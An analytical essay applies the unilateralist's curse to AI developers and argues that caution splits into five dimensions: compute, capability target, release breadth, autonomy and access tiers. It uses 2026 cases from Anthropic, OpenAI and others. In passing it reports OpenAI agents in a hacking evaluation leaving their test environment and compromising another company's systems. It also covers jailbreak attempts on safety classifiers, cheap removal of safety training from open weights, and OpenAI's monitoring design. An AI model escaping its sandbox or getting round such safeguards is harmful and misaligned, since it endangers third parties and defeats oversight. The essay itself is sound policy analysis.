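# Can AI developers be ranked from most cautious to most permissive?

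## The unilateralist's curse and its single yes-or-no decision

It is not obvious that AI developers, the companies and laboratories that train large AI models and decide who may use them, can be ranked by caution. Each makes several separate choices about risk: how much computing power to use in training, what abilities to aim for, how widely to release the finished model, how far to let it act without human approval, and which users get it with fewer safeguards. People who argue about AI policy often combine these choices and speak of "the least cautious developer". But if one developer trains an enormous model and shows it to almost nobody, while another lets anyone download a much smaller one, it is unclear which is less cautious.

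The answer matters because AI companies and their staff already assume that the least restrained firm determines how the others act. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise to keep the risks of its own models at an acceptable level whatever its rivals did, but it dropped that promise in 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. By September, AI leaders were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field, according to Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

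A decade earlier, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) had worked out a general form of this worry in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, someone will take a harmful step too often, because the decision falls to whichever actor most overestimates its value. They called this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, twenty nations can each cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth judges that it would do more good than harm, and the temperature drops for all twenty. A historical case is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

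### The model step by step

Suppose N actors each consider the same initiative. Its true value, V*, is its contribution to the common good, which is positive if the initiative makes the world better and negative if it makes it worse. No actor knows V*, so each forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error d. Errors are independent across actors, and F(d) is the probability that an error is no larger than d. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero and holds back otherwise.

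Take an initiative that is in fact harmful, so that V* is negative. An actor gets it wrong when its error is big enough to lift the estimate over zero, which means an error larger than −V*. The probability of that is

p = 1 − F(−V*).

For nothing to happen, all N actors have to judge correctly. Since the errors are independent, the chance of that is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, and the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is

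P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues work through the case V* = −1, with errors that follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1). Each actor then has a 15.9% chance of mistaking the harmful initiative for a good one. Adding actors changes the result quickly:

| Actors (N) | Chance that at least one goes ahead (P) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% |
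| 3 | 40.4% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 82.2% |
| 20 | 96.8% |

The probability is just under 50% with four actors and passes 50% with five, though the article rounds this and describes it as passing 50% at four. The probability also depends on how bad the initiative is. With five actors, the chance that at least one undertakes it is about 84% if it is worth −0.5 and about 11% if it is worth −2.

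Good initiatives, by contrast, almost always go ahead. If V* is +1, the initiative fails only if all five actors wrongly decide against it, and the chance of that is about one in ten thousand. The asymmetry comes entirely from the rule that one yes outweighs any number of noes. Where one no is enough to block an initiative, as with a veto in the United Nations Security Council, good initiatives fail too often by the same arithmetic.

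Every actor in this model wants only what is good for the world, and each is as likely to underestimate an initiative's value as to overestimate it. Harmful initiatives can still go ahead because the outcome depends on the highest estimate. The highest of five standard normal errors is 1.16 on average, enough to make an initiative worth −1 look slightly beneficial. If the decision depended on the average of the five estimates instead, the false positive rate in the case above would be only 1.3%. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), the working paper that preceded the article, proves that P approaches 1 as N grows, unless errors are bounded and the initiative is so harmful that no possible error could make it look beneficial. A bias towards optimism would make harmful steps even more likely, but that is a separate fault that would mislead a single actor too.

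### The winner's curse and the correction for it

The unilateralist's curse closely resembles the winner's curse in auction theory. Thaler (1988) described a classroom demonstration in which a teacher auctions a jar of coins to the students. The average bid will probably be well below the value of the coins, and the winning bid above it. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, are credited with first discussing the winner's curse in print, in 1971. Oil companies in the 1950s and 1960s bid for the right to drill at particular sites, and the engineers noticed that the sites their company won tended to hold less oil than expected. As Thaler and Imas (2025) explain in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, the company won only where its geologists had been especially optimistic.

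The winner's curse arises only when the object for sale has a common value, meaning it is worth roughly the same to every bidder. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) gives the example of dealers bidding for a raw diamond that each would cut and resell. The winning dealer learns that every other dealer valued the stone less, which is a reason to think the winning bid was too high. The economist Robert Wilson showed that a rational bidder therefore bids below her own best estimate, and further below it the more uncertain the value is.

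Bostrom and colleagues apply this correction to actors who care about the common good. A rational actor should judge the initiative's value on the assumption that her own estimate is the highest of all. She should assume this because her decision makes a difference only when everyone else has held back, and the fact that they held back is evidence against going ahead.

The article gives figures for how much more cautious she should be in a simple setting, where both the true values of initiatives and the errors in estimating them follow a standard normal distribution. An actor on her own should proceed on any estimate above zero. With two actors the best threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1. An actor whose estimate is exactly 0.54 would, on her own, expect a true value of 0.27, because in this setting half of any estimate is noise on average. If she also takes into account that the other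 actor's estimate fell below 0.54, the expected value drops to zero and she is indifferent.

When all four actors use the higher threshold of 1, the chance that they undertake the initiative worth −1 falls from 49.9% to about 9%. However, the chance that all four pass up an initiative worth +1 rises from less than 0.1% to about 6%. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues also consider cruder evidence, where each actor sees only a green or a red light that is right 75% of the time. Large groups take too many bad initiatives if every actor proceeds on every green light, so the actors do better to proceed on green only some of the time. If good and bad initiatives are equally common, and the good ones help as much as the bad ones harm, five actors do best when each proceeds on about 43% of green lights.

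Real decision-makers may not reason like this. The correction requires each actor to know how many others there are, how large their errors tend to be, and that they are applying the same correction. Thaler and Imas report that oil companies full of experts fell into the winner's curse, as did publishers bidding for celebrity memoirs and sports teams bidding for star players, although theorists could prove that rational bidders would avoid it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg doubt that people can carry out the full calculation, and they also propose two other remedies, sharing information and deferring to the group.

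### What the model assumes

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument and asked where it matters in practice. He thought it often matters little because institutions already compensate for the error. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, since later stages of drug testing exist to catch the dangerous ones. The curse is serious where no such check follows the first decision, namely with small chances of extreme harm, in poorly regulated fields and with new technologies. Armstrong put future AI in all three categories, which is a good reason to apply the model to AI developers and to examine its assumptions.

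The model of the unilateralist's curse assumes a single initiative. In the geoengineering example, all twenty nations estimate the value of the same spraying programme. Building advanced AI, by contrast, involves several decisions. A developer decides whether to carry out a training run, then whether to release the model, then what the released model may do, and it can be hopeful about one of these and worried about another.

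The model also gives each actor only two options, to act or not to act. An actor cannot choose something in between, such as releasing an AI model to a few hundred vetted users or releasing it widely with some abilities blocked. Bostrom and colleagues do allow for steps that can be undone, but the decision to take such a step is still yes or no. They expect the curse to persist in a milder form in these cases, with effort wasted on reversing mistakes and perhaps on a struggle between actors who disagree.

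The assumption most directly relevant to ranking is that one number captures the value of the initiative. Any two numbers can be compared, so any group of actors has a highest estimate (or a tie for it), and "the most optimistic actor" always refers to someone. However, the article also notes that value in practice seldom comes as a single, easily comparable number. It gives this as a reason why people may be unable to do the rational correction, but does not discuss whether it also casts doubt on the idea of a most optimistic actor. It seems to, because if a developer's view of a step has several parts that do not add up to one figure, there may be no highest view.

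The initiative also has the same value whoever undertakes it. Sulfate particles, for example, cool the planet equally well from any country's aircraft. AI developers, however, commonly believe that it matters who builds the AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the effect of this belief in a two-player race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. If a player thinks its own safeguards are better than its rival's, then the more it fears a catastrophe, the readier it is to move first. The paper presents this as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism is different, because the player acts because it fears what its rival would build, not because it overestimates the initiative's value.

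The model also simplifies by assuming independent errors, although real actors will often share information, according to the 2013 working paper. Developers read much of the same research and run similar tests. If their errors were perfectly correlated, P in the worked case with five developers would fall from 57.8% to 15.9%, the same as for one developer.

Together, these assumptions remove the distinction between optimism and permissiveness, which matters for actual companies. Optimism is how valuable a developer believes a given step would be for the world, while permissiveness is how far its actions go, whatever its reasons. In the basic model, every actor proceeds exactly when its estimate of that value is above zero, so the most optimistic actor is also the one most inclined to go ahead.

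A real developer makes several separate choices and can be more or less cautious in each. Each of these choices is a dimension, and the developer's positions on all the dimensions at a given date make up its profile. Five dimensions cover most of what people argue about. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to produce a model. The capability target is what the developer sets out to make the model able to do, up to automating AI research itself, which the leading companies believe could be close, according to *Pacing the Frontier*. Release breadth is how many people can get the model, from only the developer's own staff to anyone at all in the case of open weights, where the developer publishes the model's trained parameters for download and cannot recall them. Autonomy granted is how much the model may do without a person approving each step. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based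 on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) singles out this dimension as the basis for regulation. Access tiers are classes of users who get a model with a particular set of safeguards on or off. For example, Anthropic exempts certain trusted users from the filters that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons.

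## Five separate choices and how each is measured

Comparing developers on any of the five dimensions requires a scale. Training compute has a numerical scale, while capability target, release breadth and autonomy have rough lists of levels. Access tiers may have no single order.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. People usually quote the figure for the final training run, which produces the released model. It covers pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large dataset, and post-training, which then shapes its behaviour. The figure is convenient because developers know it before the run begins and outsiders can estimate it for many published models.

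However, before the final run, developers run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the final runs' share of that spending. It covers OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The last column below is the product of the other two.

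| Developer and period | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The estimates are rough. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu divided the number of operations in each run by the number a chip performs per hour in practice, then multiplied the result by the hourly price of renting a chip. They assumed that chips reach 15% to 35% of their top speed in pre-training and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. On those assumptions, a run of 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion) could cost between about $12 million and $56 million.

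The choice of measure can change which developer ranks higher. Z.ai spent about 50% more than MiniMax on research compute, but apparently less on final runs. That reversal depends on the very uncertain cost of training one MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, which was somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12% and Z.ai is ahead on both measures.

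These are also shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations. If it bought half as many as a dollar spent on final runs, a developer that put 10% of its spending into final runs would use about 18% of its operations on them.

The final run is probably the better measure if the worry is what a released model can do. Research compute matters more for dangers that arise inside a company. In 2026, OpenAI agents running a hacking evaluation compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and held back certain larger runs for longer. A measure limited to the final runs of released models would have missed most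 of this.

A third measure is all the computing power a developer uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. This total includes inference, which means running finished models for customers, so a developer can score high just because its products are popular. Research compute is more relevant to a ranking by caution, but few companies disclose it.

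### Capability target

The capability target has no unit of measurement. The best available scale ranks stated goals by how much human work the system would take over. A research assistant that follows instructions ranks low, an automated AI researcher ranks higher, and superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly everything) ranks highest.

OpenAI has published two dated goals of this kind. It wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026, a system that could do clearly specified research work while people directed it. By March 2028 it wants an automated AI researcher that could set its own research questions. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company had reached the intern goal by its own metrics and described strong progress towards the researcher. OpenAI's position on this dimension is therefore set by its goal of building the automated researcher,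 although it had not yet built one.

A developer that aims for modest capabilities may still end up with a dangerous model, because models can gain capabilities that no one aimed for. Anthropic tested its Mythos 5 model on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company had not explicitly trained the model for this task, yet models of this class beat specialised protein models at it.

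*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists three indicators of what a model can already do. In increasing order of accuracy and cost, they are training compute, benchmark scores and tests for specific dangerous abilities. None of them measures what the developer is trying to build next.

Stated goals are weak evidence even of that. Announcing an ambitious goal is easy and may attract investors, and a developer can pursue one without announcing it. What a company trains its models to do is harder to fake. For example, OpenAI released two cybersecurity models three months apart in 2026, and only the later one shows a higher capability target. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the company trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer security requests and did not intend a significant gain in ability. Its *Expanding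 Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to refuse less and to get better at finding unknown software flaws and combining them into attacks.

### Release breadth

The standard scale for release breadth comes from Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, who set out six levels after studying releases from 2018 to 2022:

1. Fully closed: only the developer's own staff, or some of them, can use the system.
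2. Staged: the developer widens access over time, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.
3. Hosted: outsiders use the model through a website or app, but it stays on the developer's servers.
4. API access: outsiders can also build their own software on the hosted model.
5. Downloadable: outsiders can get the model's weights.
6. Fully open: the developer also publishes everything else, including the training data and code.

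Most well-known "open" models are at the fifth level. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, calls these models "open weights" and reserves "open source" for models that come with their data and code.

The list is not quite a single scale. A staged release is a schedule that could end at any of the later levels. Solaiman also treats gated or public access as a separate decision, since a developer can offer a hosted model to everyone or only to approved users. A model on a public website therefore reaches more people than one offered through an API to a few partners, although it comes lower on the list.

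The levels correspond more closely to how much control the developer gives up than to how many people can use the model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on one's own hardware takes at least eight H100 chips, even in a compressed form. The chips cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity, while a free chatbot needs only a browser. But anyone with the hardware can host an open-weight model and sell access to it, and developers sometimes publish small versions that run on a personal computer. The original developer cannot limit how far the model spreads.

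Openly released models also differ in how restrictive their licences are. Lambert describes licences that require companies with revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement, require branding, or prohibit certain uses. But these conditions probably make little difference to who can get a model. Courts have tested few of them, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

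A developer's choice can also differ from what happens. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. The planned release shows how permissive Stability AI was, even though the danger depends on the leak.

### Autonomy granted

The question of autonomy arises mainly for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, defined five levels by the role left to the user. They illustrated each with the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

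| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises documents on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The user can take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and regularly asks the user for direction. |
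| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch. |

All five cases use the same model, tools and computer, so the differences come entirely from the design. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is the developer's decision and does not follow automatically from capability.

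They also separate autonomy from what an agent can do. An agent that can only use a calculator might run unsupervised all day, while one with access to many tools might check with its user before every step. The calculator agent has more autonomy but is surely less dangerous. Toh and Jain use a different scale, from 0 to 4, that partly accounts for what an agent can do. At its top level, a system can acquire resources, start further agents or modify its own deployment.

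Approval may also be a weak check. Users who approve many requests may stop reading them. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that can earn money on its own after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval. In their scheme the "user" can be another AI agent, so a level-4 agent might never consult a person.

The levels also do not measure how much work each person oversees. Fortune reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can coordinate more than a thousand other agents on one project. A person who approves the work of such a team can check only a small part of it.

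Finally, the developer often leaves part of the decision to its customers. In August 2026 OpenAI urged its cybersecurity customers to switch their agents from a full-access mode to one that automatically reviews risky actions before the agents take them, and used default settings to encourage the switch. Customers could apparently still choose full access. A developer's position on autonomy therefore includes both the most autonomy it permits and the level it sets by default.

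### Access tiers

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving cyber defenders better AI tools than attackers and describes the controls this requires: identity checks, limits on what each user can do with the model, and monitoring. The fullest description of a developer's tiers is a table of user classes and the safeguards for each.

In November 2026, OpenAI had three main tiers for cybersecurity work. Ordinary users got standard safeguards. Approved defenders in a tier called Daybreak Blue got fewer refusals on some models, and organisations that passed stricter checks could join Daybreak Red, which also offered specialised hacking models. That August, OpenAI had compared access levels on advanced requests, such as getting around a login system. Its general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and only 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through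 Red, completed 95.0%. For accounts it judged to be higher-risk, OpenAI made its Astra model refuse a broader range of requests than it did for ordinary users.

A developer's access tiers can't always be ranked by permissiveness. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Approved cyber defenders got the model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned a programme to give selected biologists the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards, but with the cybersecurity ones. Neither group's version would be more permissive overall, because each would allow requests that the other blocks.

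It can even be unclear whether a policy change makes a developer more cautious or more permissive. Suppose a developer has a model that can write working cyberattacks, and 1,000 people want to use it for that, of whom 40 are vetted defenders. The developer could refuse all of them, serve only the 40, or serve everyone. Introducing a tier for vetted users makes the developer more permissive if it previously refused everyone, but more cautious if it previously served everyone.

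One way to compare policies is to list every pair of a user and a request that each developer would serve. If one policy serves all the pairs that another does and some more, it is clearly more permissive. But many policies cannot be ranked this way, because each serves some pairs that the other does not. One developer might give 40 organisations a model with nearly all its cybersecurity safeguards off, while another turns off only a few safeguards for thousands of people. Anthropic and OpenAI differed in roughly this way in April 2026. About 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its programme, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The number of users alone does not determine which policy was more permissive, especially as the models also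 differed.

In such cases, a developer that serves vetted defenders is more permissive than one that refuses them, whichever policy would do less harm, because permissiveness concerns only what the developer does. OpenAI argues that defenders need advanced tools before attackers deploy their own, and its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) adds that access should scale with trust. If that is right, refusing everyone may be the more dangerous policy, but this is a belief about the value of a step, which comes under optimism.

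### Testing whether two choices are separate

Two dimensions are separate if a developer can change its position on one while holding the other fixed. Most pairs pass this test. Feng and colleagues varied autonomy while keeping the model the same. OpenAI urged its cybersecurity customers to give their agents less autonomy but kept the customers in the same tier. It also restrained compute while widening access, holding back larger training runs for future versions as it prepared Astra for release.

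Release breadth and access tiers are the hardest pair to separate, because both concern who gets what. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 count as two models, Anthropic released one widely and the other narrowly, but if they count as one, Anthropic released it widely with a restricted tier. Treating the limits on Mythos 5 as both a narrow release and a strict tier would count the same caution twice. The simplest solution is to count models by their trained weights. Release breadth is then how many people get the model in any form, and access tiers are how the safeguards differ among them. This rule still leaves some borderline cases, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training GPT-5.6 Sol further.

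Under this rule, hosted models pass the test because safeguard tiers and general availability can each change while the other stays the same. OpenAI offered both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol to ordinary users with standard safeguards, but Daybreak Blue reduced refusals only on GPT-6 Sol, so the tiers changed while general availability did not. Anthropic planned at launch to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for two weeks and then charge extra for it, which would have reduced how many people used the model without changing anyone's safeguards.

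The test fails for open weights. Once people have downloaded a model, they can remove its safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, another Meta model, for under $200 worth of computing. A developer may still vet users for tiers on its own hosted version, but those tiers no longer control who can use the model without safeguards. A developer that keeps a model in-house has no outside users to sort into tiers, though it can still limit the model to some of its staff. Release breadth and access tiers are separate choices for a developer that hosts its models, but publishing the weights largely decides both.

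### How the choices constrain one another

Two choices can pass the test and still be related. Compute and capability are the clearest case, since a developer needs enough computing power to reach an ambitious target. It may need less as training methods improve, and a developer behind the leaders can learn from their results and skip many failed experiments. It can also train on a rival's output, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu mention that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. They think this might explain why MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs, but Z.ai does not fit the pattern, and three companies are too few to tell.

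Computing power also limits release, because a developer that hosts its model must run it for every user. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 to subscribers in stages, citing uncertain demand and limited capacity. Someone who saw only the restricted access might have mistaken it for caution. Open weights avoid this limit because other people supply the hardware.

Capability in turn affects how much autonomy is worth granting. A developer can make a strong agent ask permission at every step, but there is little benefit in letting an agent work alone if it is too weak to finish the task. Capability also complicates the measurement of autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent first without help from a user, then with increasing help until it succeeds, and assigning its level of autonomy from the help it needed. An agent designed to work alone would then receive a lower level than its developer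 intended if it needed help to succeed.

Publishing a model's weights limits the developer's control over autonomy as well as tiers. A developer that hosts a model can require approval for certain actions or stop an agent partway through a task. If it publishes the weights, anyone can use them to build an agent that never asks for approval.

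## How developers combined caution and aggression in 2026

The table below shows where seven developers stood on the five dimensions in late 2026. The compute figures, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), cover all the computing power each developer was using at the end of 2025. They are in millions of H100 equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets. The last three columns describe the model named in the first column. Meta has two rows because it released two very different models in the same week. A dash means the table does not give a position, though the developer may well have disclosed it.

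| Developer, model and date | Computing power | Capability target | Release breadth | Autonomy granted | Access tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Stronger models within months (stated in June) | Hosted, for all users | Long unsupervised work, over a week in one project (June) | Three levels for cybersecurity, and a programme for life sciences |
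| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Hosted, for approved organisations, then paying customers | Works directly in other software, and OpenAI monitors all tool use | Three levels for cybersecurity, and stricter refusals for higher-risk accounts |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November) | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | — | Hosted, for businesses and consumers | — | A trusted-access programme (described for an earlier Gemini 4 model) |
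| Meta, Muse Wonder (12 October) | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone | Closed weights | — | — |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open (15 October) | Same company total | Same goal | Open weights | Whoever runs the model decides | None that Meta can enforce on downloaded copies |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | — | — | — | — |
| Moonshot (K3) and DeepSeek (September) | No estimate, probably less than any of the above | — | Open weights | Whoever runs the model decides | None that they can enforce on downloaded copies |

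Compute is the only column with numbers, and even there the order is uncertain. OpenAI has the highest median estimate. If the errors in Epoch AI's estimates are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the chance that OpenAI used more compute than Google DeepMind is only about 60%, while the chance that it used more than Anthropic is about 90%. Google DeepMind's range is wide because Epoch AI does not know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

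These totals are also a poor guide to the size of any training run, since about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to inference. They become outdated quickly, too. OpenAI's computing power grew roughly 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, and the company has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, around three times its 2025 budget.

The capability column is even weaker because developers state their goals loosely. Meta's target of "personal superintelligence" is, taken literally, more ambitious than OpenAI's automated researcher, but Meta's launch announcement gives no definition or date for it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that he personally believed the company had already reached artificial general intelligence, but left users to decide whether its new model met the definition. Such statements are a poor basis for ranking the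 two companies.

Google moved quickly from narrow to wide release. On 30 September it gave its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026). Thirteen days later it opened the model to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program, monitoring of the model and external safety tests. On 28 October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a stronger model with leading cybersecurity abilities (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026), and opened it to the same four groups thirteen days later (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026).

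The Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek are among the leading developers of open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. People use open models heavily. On 3 August DeepSeek overtook Google as the most requested developer on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

### Anthropic restricts a model, then releases its successors

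In April 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

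Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners were to use it for defence, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted all its users to have models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these safeguards first on a less dangerous model.

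This policy was cautious on how widely to release the model, but not on the other dimensions. Anthropic had already trained the model and let it look for flaws with little or no human steering.

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its new safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. If a request seems to concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic made the classifiers broad so it could release the model sooner. As a result, Opus 4.8 handled most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones.

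On the same day, Anthropic gave the Glasswing organisations Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anyone who fully defeats Fable 5's classifiers has the equivalent of Mythos 5, so whether the wide release of Fable 5 was cautious depends on how well those classifiers work. Outsiders in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat them and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a general method for getting round the safeguards. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely. It aims instead to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers before they do much harm.

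Anthropic had clearly become more permissive about how widely it released its models. Everyone with Mythos Preview could upgrade to Mythos 5, and everyone else could now use Fable 5. The new models could also work alone for longer than any earlier Claude model. In one project, Mythos 5 spent more than a week on genomics research with only high-level human direction. The classifiers that restrict what the model will help with don't limit how long it can work unsupervised.

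Anthropic tightened its monitoring by starting to keep all traffic on models of this class, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. None of the five dimensions covers this kind of monitoring, so a profile can leave out some of a developer's caution.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to comply (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Two weeks later, the Commerce Department allowed it to restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

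Later in the year Anthropic also widened access to the less restricted versions. On 6 October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals who apply and qualify. It kept the same division between versions in the next pair of models, launched on 9 November. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), which lacks those safeguards (Gangwar, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, 2026).

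The price of a million output tokens (the fragments of text a model produces) had meanwhile fallen from $125 for Mythos Preview to $40 for Mythos 5.2, so approved users could buy about three times as much output with the same budget.

### OpenAI pauses some training, then releases Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left a test environment and compromised another company's systems. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Astra had played no part in the July incident.

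OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model's cyber capabilities as critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

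A wider slowdown followed. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, and the company gave no date for starting it. Smaller runs, other research and product work continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

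OpenAI used the time to improve its security and monitoring. Its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators. The most serious alerts go straight to staff, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that monitoring increases the computing needed for the inference it covers by roughly 20%.

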